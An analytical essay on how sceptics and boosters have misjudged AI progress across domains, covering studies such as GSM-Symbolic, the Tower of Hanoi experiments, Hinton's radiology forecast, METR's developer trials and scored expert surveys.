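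Miscounting letters evidently doesn't show that AI can't do advanced mathematics. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs found that Google's AI Overview still reported P's in the word "Google" and that ChatGPT had trouble counting the N's in the days of the week, though models were by then solving historic problems in mathematics. The free products that make these mistakes may run on smaller models than the ones that solve research problems, so this doesn't prove that a single model did both. But AI could do advanced mathematics before letter counting had been perfected.

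### Five small kiwis

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple tested 25 models on altered versions of school word problems (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). They turned 100 problems from the GSM-8K benchmark into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible.

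The models did much worse when a problem included a detail that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Details like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. For several models, accuracy didn't recover even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the distraction.

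Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. They did not forecast how good later models would become at mathematics, but a reader who took the hypothesis as a permanent limit would have been wrong within nine months. The paper defines logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a novel goal, which fairly describes proving a new olympiad theorem. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini did this at the International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the contest's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

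The kiwi result also has a less sweeping explanation, which Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest. If nearly every number in the training problems was needed, a model will learn to use every number. That is a serious fault, but it is a learned habit and may not show what the model could do after different training. The researchers also wrote that nobody would expect a schoolchild who really understood mathematics to score differently when the names in a problem changed. This sounds right, but we'd need to give schoolchildren the problems to know.

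### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution while the method stays the same.

In June 2025, Apple researchers used this puzzle and three others to test models trained to reason at length, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). Once a puzzle was large enough, accuracy fell to almost zero. As the puzzles neared that size, the models reasoned for less time, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Writing the algorithm into the prompt didn't help on the two puzzles where the researchers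 tried it, the Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle.

One innocent explanation is that the model makes an occasional slip and a longer solution gives it more chances to do so. We can check this roughly. Claude's accuracy with seven disks was a little under 80%. If we call it 80% and assume the same risk of error on every move (about 1 in 570), the model should have done as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Expected success | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actual success |
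|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | Nearly perfect |
| 7 | 127 | 80% | Under 80% |
| 8 | 255 | 64% | Almost none |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17% | Almost none |

The fall at eight disks is far too steep for random slips to explain. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, attributed it to limits on the length of the models' output. It argued that the results "do not support claims about fundamental reasoning limitations". It also objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirmed.

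The critics were right about the impossible puzzles, but Claude also failed a river crossing that takes only 11 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested the Tower of Hanoi and found that output limits were not the main cause of failure. The sceptics had the stronger case on the narrow question of whether the models could solve these puzzles.

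Shojaee and colleagues were fairly careful about the wider question. They wrote that current methods "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and acknowledged that their puzzles were only a "narrow slice of reasoning tasks". They also warned against using a task's complexity to judge how hard it is for a model, since river crossings may have been harder simply because the web has fewer examples of them. The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got more attention than it deserved because of its title, especially from people who already considered language models overhyped.

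In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus did draw the wider conclusion. He wrote that Herbert Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957, so if a billion-dollar system couldn't, the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that we build computers to do better than that, and that an AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a machine's reliability.

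This makes reliable execution part of the definition of AGI, which is reasonable. But inferring what models like Claude and o3-mini could ever do from what those two did in 2025 requires a further premise. Marcus's premise was that neural networks generalise only within the range of their training data, as he had argued since 1998. AGI has no agreed test, so nobody can say yet whether his forecast is right. The olympiad gold medals the following month didn't refute it, although many people saw them as an answer to the Apple paper.

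The medals also came from new models. None of the models already available had earned even a bronze. The best averaged 13 points out of 42, and the others, including close relatives of the ones Apple tested, averaged 7 or less. Someone who inferred in June 2025 that models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi would also do badly at olympiad problems would have been right about those models but wrong about the ones announced weeks later.

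By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). Single models still failed with more than five or six disks. As with ARC-AGI-3, better software around a model removed a weakness that had looked like a limit of the model itself.

### From medals to theorems

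In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (July 2025), Marcus and Davis called the olympiad gold medals "awfully impressive", but cautioned that the skills the contest tests are far from the most important ones in research. They also saw little reason to assume that the companies' undisclosed methods would work on other kinds of problem. These were sensible objections to inferring research ability from contest scores.

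Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year. Marcus and Davis then called this "pure fantasy", on the evidence that an AI system had autonomously proved only one theorem of even middling importance, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996. They assumed that AI would not transform mathematics within a year after achieving so little in the field over the previous 29 years.

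A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, and in November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That proof came after Schmidt's deadline, and a "world-class mathematician" might also have to choose good problems and build new theories, but "pure fantasy" was still badly wrong. Marcus and Davis had good reasons to doubt Schmidt's prediction, but those reasons didn't justify predicting the opposite.

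The mathematician Daniel Litt was more careful that same week. Simon Willison (2025) quotes him asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answering "Obviously not". The proof came 16 months later, but Litt had only denied that it was *clearly* coming, and he added that some of the obstacles might soon be overcome or might already have been.

His list of obstacles included long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data, and he thought many of these also kept AI from doing ordinary jobs. If so, AI should have become capable of research mathematics and ordinary jobs at about the same time. Instead, the proof came while even the best model still fell short of the professional on most freelance projects. Rewards turned out to be much clearer in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, than in most work.

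### Why unreliable models can still reach expert level

Sceptics have often conflated the claim that models fail unpredictably, including on tasks that look trivial, with the claim that they can't reach expert level in some other domain.

The first claim has held up, as users find new failures after developers fix the famous ones. But the evidence comes mostly from older or smaller models, so it is unclear how often the strongest models of late 2026 fail in this way. The second claim has proved false in chess and mathematics. It remains open in domains such as choosing research questions, where there are few tests and the results so far are poor.

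The first claim doesn't imply the second, because an unreliable system can still produce expert work if something filters out its failures. Suppose that 95% of a model's proofs are wrong, and nobody can predict which. If a computer checks every proof, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that is valid (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). This model would be very useful to a mathematician, but a hospital couldn't use a model with the same error rate for diagnoses, because it would have no quick way to tell which five or so in every 100 were correct.

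In December 2024, a commenter on *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, made only the first claim. The commenter wrote that miscounted letters showed the systems were not generally reliable outside the cases developers had trained and tested them on, though this didn't make them useless. That claim has held up much better than the forecasts. The same commenter also expected many systems tailored to particular problems to win out over a single general one, which looks doubtful now that general-purpose models lead in so many domains.

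### Mitchell's argument about reliability

Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, has a reply that doesn't assume any limit on what AI can do. In her essay for The Yale Review, she accepts that AI systems have earned olympiad gold and helped to solve long-standing problems, but she questions what a high score lets us predict.

A person who passes the bar exam can probably handle related questions too. That prediction rests partly on the unstated assumption that candidates haven't memorised thousands of books. A model may have, in which case its score can be an accurate count of right answers but support much weaker predictions than the same score would for a person. When a small change in wording makes a model fail, as in the kiwi problem, it shows that the usual prediction was unsafe.

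A system can also give correct answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that was very accurate at classifying photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. Testing it on more photographs from the same source would not have exposed the problem, because they would have had the same pattern of rulers. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments for this kind of error, and Mitchell wants AI researchers to do the same. Apple's altered word problems are a good example of such a control.

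Her argument matters most where a mistake is harmful and hard to spot. Users could send difficult cases to a person if a model always failed at the same kind, but when it fails on an easy variant of something it has just done well, they have to check everything or accept the risk.

Mitchell overstates her case when she writes that benchmark performance "rarely predicts" what a system can do in the real world. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on many conventional benchmarks, also leads on the Remote Labor Index. Benchmarks seem reasonably good at predicting which of two models will do better at real work, but much worse at predicting how well either will do it. Her kiwi example also comes from 2024 models, and that study would be well worth repeating on models from late 2026.

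The argument is also a problem for sceptical forecasts, because if a high score doesn't mean the same thing in a model as in a person, a low score doesn't either. We'd be right to doubt the mathematics of a person who couldn't count the r's in "strawberry", but only because letter-counting and mathematical ability go together in people.

### What the errors have in common

Several of these inferences relied on the assumption that abilities linked in people would also be linked in machines. People who play championship chess tend to be generally intelligent, and people learn to count long before they learn advanced mathematics. But Deep Blue reached the top of chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and language models became good at mathematics largely through reinforcement learning on answers that a computer could check. The inference from dull fiction to weak research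 relies on the same kind of assumption, though it is not yet clear whether that inference is wrong.

The forecasts about the Tower of Hanoi and research mathematics had a different fault. They were based on what existing systems had done. That record was accurate, but it quickly went out of date as developers trained the next models in a new way.

These cases are famous partly because the sceptics were proved wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often sceptics are wrong. They do suggest that a sceptical argument is more useful when it can be tested. Hofstadter named the ability he thought a chess champion would need, and Deep Blue clearly won without it. The claim that "models can't really reason" is much harder to test, because the people who make it rarely specify which task would prove them wrong.

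## How have strong results in one domain misled boosters?

Boosters expect more from AI than the typical forecaster of their time. They have usually been right that a system was strong at something but wrong about what followed. Often they saw a machine do one part of a job and concluded that it would soon do the whole job. AI later became able to do several of the tasks they named, so their record is harder to judge than the sceptics'.

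### Ten years to a chess champion

Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years in a banquet speech on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). The first was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.

Simon and Newell had some grounds for confidence. With a colleague, Cliff Shaw, they had written a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and they were working on a chess program. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces a passage in which they also relied on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read the articles about the chess program and laughed at the forecast, "because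 I knew too much about chess".

The best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an archive of AI predictions. Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 1997, so what was predicted to take ten years took almost forty.

The speech also included the much wider prediction that machines would "in a visible future" handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. More than forty years after that deadline, the best model still falls short of professionals on most freelance projects.

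Boosters assumed, without saying so, that logic and chess were a fair sample of thinking. Both are hard for people, and a person who masters them can usually learn most other kinds of intellectual work. But both also have exact rules, which suited the computers of the time. Simon and Newell acknowledged that computers had so far worked mainly on well-structured problems, but they expected programs that used rules of thumb to handle the rest. The methods Deep Blue later used to win at chess were no help with other problems.

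### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Deep learning had just transformed image analysis, which is central to radiologists' work. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two prominent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

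The ten years ended in 2026, and radiologists are doing well. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. The American College of Radiology expected the number nationwide to grow by 26% over 30 years. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which suggests that hospitals are short of them.

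Hinton's prediction held up much better on the task itself. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet* on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening and raised no more false alarms than pairs of radiologists without it, who detected 73.8%. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance. Interim results had shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

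Knowable Magazine concludes that Hinton was right about performance, since AI now matches or exceeds radiologists. The Swedish trial is excellent evidence for using AI to assist radiologists, but it doesn't quite establish that AI matches or exceeds them. It compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show how well AI would do alone, and it covered only one kind of scan.

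Hinton assumed that a radiologist's job is reading images. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* reports that he later admitted he had looked too narrowly at image analysis, although he still thinks the general direction of his prediction was right. Even a large saving on one task can be a small share of the total work. If reading screening mammograms took up a tenth of a department's time, a 44% cut in that reading would save about 4% of the department's time, which a modest rise in demand for scans could absorb.

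Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which was riskier. Training a radiologist takes more than a decade, so a shortage caused by bad advice lasts for years. The New Republic article's author, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### A million robotaxis

In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2020 it had none. By then Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, had opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Waymo has since expanded to several other American cities, one at a time, and has done more than Tesla to make robotaxis available.

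Here too, the strength was real. Cars could already drive themselves for long stretches, and a person who drives well for an hour is generally a competent driver. But a car that needs human help once every 1,000 miles will seem flawless on a test ride, while a taxi with the same failure rate that covers 50,000 miles a year will need help about once a week. Going from one intervention per thousand miles to one per million means doubling the distance between interventions ten times. METR estimated that Tesla's software doubled it about every 20 months, and at that rate ten doublings take almost 17 years.

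### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. The previous model had scored near the bottom 10%. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* describes the hope that such technology would become a "force multiplier" and bring legal services to people who couldn't afford a lawyer.

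In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) compared the same GPT-4 score with a different group of test-takers. Tech Brew (2024) explains that the 90th-percentile figure came from ranking GPT-4 against people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July.

| Compared with | Overall percentile | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | – |
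| July test-takers | 69th | About 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| People who passed | 48th | 15th |

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject the re-analysis. The lower estimates depend on assumptions about how different groups score. Both sides accept the score of 297, which is high enough to pass everywhere the exam is used. But GPT-4 was clearly weaker on the essays, the part closest to a lawyer's written work, than its headline percentile suggested.

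It would have been unsafe to infer from the bar exam that GPT-4 could do legal work, even if it had scored at the 90th percentile. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, whereas a client may leave out the one that decides the case. People who pass the bar have usually spent years at law school, so the exam needs to test only some of their skills. A model that passes has demonstrated only those skills. Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, describes a bar association course on whether the result indicates competence as a lawyer. Testing GPT-4 on lawyers' real files would have answered that question better than any recalculation of the percentile.

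### A trial with experienced programmers

By early 2025, optimism about AI coding tools had spread beyond boosters. In one well-known experiment, programmers with AI had finished 56% faster, but they were writing a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the gain carried over to large, mature projects.

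METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

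On average, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. Afterwards, they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | – |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | – |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | – |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | – |
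| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured from August 2025, ten returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured from August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The developers misjudged only how much AI would help. Their forecasts of how long each task would take with AI correlated at 0.64 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones.

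Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was worse on tasks they knew well, and they complained that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, but the sample was too small to separate their effects. They also warned against applying the result to small new projects or to later models.

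The warning about later models was justified. In February 2026, METR (2026) published the estimates in the last two rows of the table. Both intervals include zero, so they don't prove on their own that AI saved time. But METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably put people off as well. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their recorded times unreliable.

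The picture is therefore quite different from early 2025, though nobody has a precise number. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, who said they produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI, according to the publisher O'Reilly. Value can rise by a different amount from speed because AI leads people to take on different tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard they would otherwise have skipped. Such reports deserve caution because people in an earlier trial misjudged the direction of AI's effect. O'Reilly also cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million automated build and test runs, which found that total activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on the main version of the code fell by 7%.

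METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI but varying the model. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is the speedup from using one model instead of another, on a task with an unusually clear measure of success, so it can't be compared directly with the 19%.

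People who cite the slowdown as evidence about today's tools repeat the sceptics' mistake of judging new models by old ones. The trial's more durable finding is that experienced people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

### A software chart read as a forecast for office work

The tasks behind METR's time-horizon chart come from software and research, but many readers took the chart as a forecast for office work in general. The writer Benjamin Todd made a careful version of this argument. He said AI hadn't automated knowledge work because real jobs are ill-defined, need a lot of context and run over days or weeks, but the chart suggested "that's about to change".

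Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, pointed out that METR's paper made no claim about tasks in general, and that people on social media had generalized its result. He also thought that developers had probably trained their models especially hard on software, so results in other domains could look different. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the chart itself for using artificial tasks and for basing human completion times on a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers.

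One of the chart's main authors conceded much of this in January 2026, in a reply published by METR (2026). Horizons differ widely between domains, and the author puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The test tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that last for months require working with other people. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

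The author still defended the long-run trend on software and research tasks, in which models' time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and the forecast that models would reach month-long tasks (167 working hours) in 2030. That forecast now looks too slow. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, so a month is only two doublings away. Even at seven months per doubling, models would get there in early 2028. Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest software horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

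So the chart's forecast for software was too low, while some readers expected far too much of it in other domains. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the chart is misleading even about research inside AI companies. By his reconstruction, extending it to September 2026 gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the horizon at Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

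A rough check supports the low figure for OpenAI. Fitting METR's curve to the success rates OpenAI reported (46% on tasks of two to four hours, 35% on tasks of four to eight) gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But the same curve gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, so much of Naam's large ratio comes from requiring 80% success. An 80% horizon is also fragile, because if a fifth of the tasks people delegate are impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 80%.

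At a 50% success rate, the gap is still about eighteenfold (2.2 hours versus a working week), though the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Naam is right that nobody should read the chart as a measure of what a company can delegate, but his ratios exaggerate how wrong that reading is.

### Right about the task, wrong about the date?

The boosters' best reply is that critics judge their forecasts unfairly. Several of the forecasts got a date or a profession wrong but were right about what machines would be able to do, and some of the gaps that critics cited closed soon afterwards.

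| Forecast | The task | The date | The wider conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell on chess, 1957 | Right | 30 years late | Machines still can't do all human work |
| Hinton on radiology, 2016 | Largely right for some scans | Roughly right for those scans | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Musk on robotaxis, 2019 | Right in some cities | Wrong | Wrong about a million Teslas |
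| GPT-4 as a lawyer, 2023 | It passed the exam | – | The exam couldn't show it |
| Programmers on AI's speed-up, 2025 | Probably right by 2026 | Wrong when they made it | Unclear for software as a whole |

The reply works best for the programmers. Their error was large, but better models probably removed most of it within a year, and someone who invested in AI coding tools in early 2025 would have little to regret. The reply also works fairly well for Hinton's prediction, but not for his advice. A hospital that bought image-reading software because of his remark may have done well, but a student who gave up radiology because of it lost a good career.

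Simon's forecast is harder to defend on the grounds that a machine eventually did the task. He predicted it would take ten years and it took forty, so the forecast would have been useless to anyone planning around it, and his claim about all human work is still false. If a forecast counts as right whenever a machine eventually does the task, almost any forecast of success will turn out to be right. The bar exam is a different case because GPT-4 had already passed when people drew their conclusions. Later improvements in legal AI can't make the exam result better evidence than it was then.

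Some of these forecasts rest on the sceptics' premise, applied in the other direction. Hofstadter concluded that computers wouldn't become chess champions without general intelligence, while Simon took their progress at chess and logic as a sign that general ability was on its way. Both assumed that a mind good enough at chess would also have general intelligence. That assumption works well for people, but computers became chess champions without having general intelligence. Those who expected GPT-4 to be able to work as a lawyer because of its exam score made the same kind of assumption.

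The premise doesn't fully explain these errors. Hinton's main error was to mistake a task for a job, which people can do without comparing machines to humans. A hospital could make the same mistake after buying an excellent scanner. Musk and the programmers stayed within a single domain and generalised from its easier parts, Musk from long uneventful drives and the programmers from small self-contained programs. Labels such as "driving" and "coding" hid how different the harder parts were.

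## What do scored forecasts show about errors between domains?

Researchers have collected forecasts about AI from many people and scored them later. These forecasts are a fairer test of how well people predict AI than famous mistakes like Simon's and Hinton's. People mostly expected AI to take longer to master mathematics than it did. It is less clear how well they predicted the order in which AI would master other domains, partly because many of the dates they gave are still in the future.

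### Eight tasks in the order researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent in mid-2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The 352 people who replied (21%) estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks and four jobs. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to, and a job once machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so some tasks had as few as 24 respondents.

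The dates below are the years by which the respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance of success. The third column applies a stricter rule than the survey's. It has a "yes" only if public evidence shows AI meeting the survey's wording, including any condition about working without human help.

| Task or job | Expected in 2016 | Shown by December 2026? | Where judgement comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
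| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Very probably | Graders disagreed in 2023, but models are much stronger now |
| Write a high-scoring school history essay | 2026 | Yes | Graders disagreed in early 2023 |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | No | Driverless taxis cover only part of the job |
| Work in retail | 2031 | No | Much of the job is physical |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2049 | No | Models have beaten trained writers only on short passages |
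| Work as a surgeon | 2053 | No | Help with one step of an operation wouldn't count |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2059 | In part | AI must also choose the theorems |
| Work as an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, by region | No | Agents do many tasks, but people set the direction |

We can check the order the researchers predicted by comparing each task AI has done with each one it hasn't. If we don't count the mathematics task as done, AI has done two of the eight tasks, and the researchers were right in all 12 comparisons. If we do count it, they were right in 11 of 15. Their four errors were expecting AI to manage truck driving, retail work, a bestselling novel and surgery before mathematics.

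The list also mixes tasks with jobs, and respondents gave much later dates when asked about jobs. They gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* within 45 years and a 50% chance of being able to do every *job* within 122 years, although the two should happen at nearly the same time. If the wording also delayed the dates for truck driving and shop work, respondents expected those abilities even further ahead of mathematics than the table suggests.

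### Did mathematics come early?

The 2016 question required AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with the theorems as well. Models are still weak at choosing worthwhile problems, so a strict grader could decide that AI has not met this standard.

A later survey included a question that is easier to grade. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 tasks. One task was to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. The researchers expected AI to do this last of the 39, in 27 years, and to prove publishable theorems next to last, in 22 years. They expected AI to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19 years and to install the electrical wiring in a new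 house in 17.

Solutions to two Millennium problems appeared within about three years. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

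The survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and the Riemann proof probably fails that condition. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution of the cycle double cover conjecture may be a better match, if that problem is famous enough to count. But even if none of these results counts, it would be hard to argue that AI is still 24 years from the milestone. Robots that can wire a house unaided seem much further away, so the researchers almost certainly got the order of these two tasks wrong.

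ChatGPT's arrival seems to have changed researchers' expectations of AI more in writing than in mathematics. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected wait until AI could write a bestselling novel shortened by about six years, while the expected wait for it to produce publishable theorems didn't change. The theorem estimate is imprecise, though, and a shift of seven years in either direction would fit the data.

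### How well did researchers rank the other tasks?

Two attempts to grade the surveys reached different conclusions about the ranking. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks by February 2023, close to the about nine that respondents expected. He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast for an event that occurs scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09.

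The researchers' forecasts scored 0.21. When Levermore shuffled their predicted dates among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they knew which areas would advance fastest.

That comparison overstates the researchers' skill. A forecaster who expected nine tasks to be achieved, had no idea which, and so gave every task the same 28% would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the researchers' views on which tasks were easier added almost nothing to their good estimate of the total. However, Levermore rounded their probabilities down to the nearest of three values, which made their forecasts look somewhat less accurate than they were.

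Forecasts in the 2022 survey, which repeated the same 32 questions, were much less accurate. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that nine tasks had arrived earlier than respondents expected and none later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT accomplished five of the tasks about three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected AI to accomplish the tasks correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

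Alexander suspects that respondents give whatever delay sounds reasonable, regardless of the year. In 2016, people asked when AI would have an even chance of writing a good history essay typically said 2023, which was exactly right. In 2022, they said 2025. (The 2026 in the table also includes people asked for their probability by a fixed date, who tend to give later answers.) If he is right, the 2016 survey was partly lucky. Its dates for mathematics were the main exception, since respondents in 2022 moved the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, while the date for the typical task moved three years later.

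It is also unfair to blame the respondents for some of the apparent errors in order. In both surveys, the task they expected soonest was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, and AI still hadn't done it when Alexander graded them. Levermore thinks this is because no lab had seriously tried. He guessed that if the top labs had spent a year on Angry Birds, Atari games, laundry and learning Go from few games, they would have had a 40–50% chance of succeeding at two of the four. Graders can see only what labs have done, which depends on what developers want to pay for, even though the survey asked what labs could do.

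The grading is uncertain. Levermore at first counted the video game StarCraft as done, then changed his mind after Alexander objected. He thought the true number of completed tasks could be from 7 to 15. With errors that large, the surveys can't establish the order of tasks a few years apart, but they can support a claim about mathematics because respondents placed it decades after the others.

### An olympiad gold medal at 2.3%

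The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people for probabilities, and many of its questions had clear answers. Some of the participants were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events of all kinds. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The table shows the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened on four AI questions.

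| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. A single general underestimate of language models would produce all four errors, so they aren't independent. The olympiad result surprised both groups most, which fits the record of the surveys. But no question in the table involves physical work, so the tournament can't show whether forecasters expected progress in mathematics and robotics in the wrong order.

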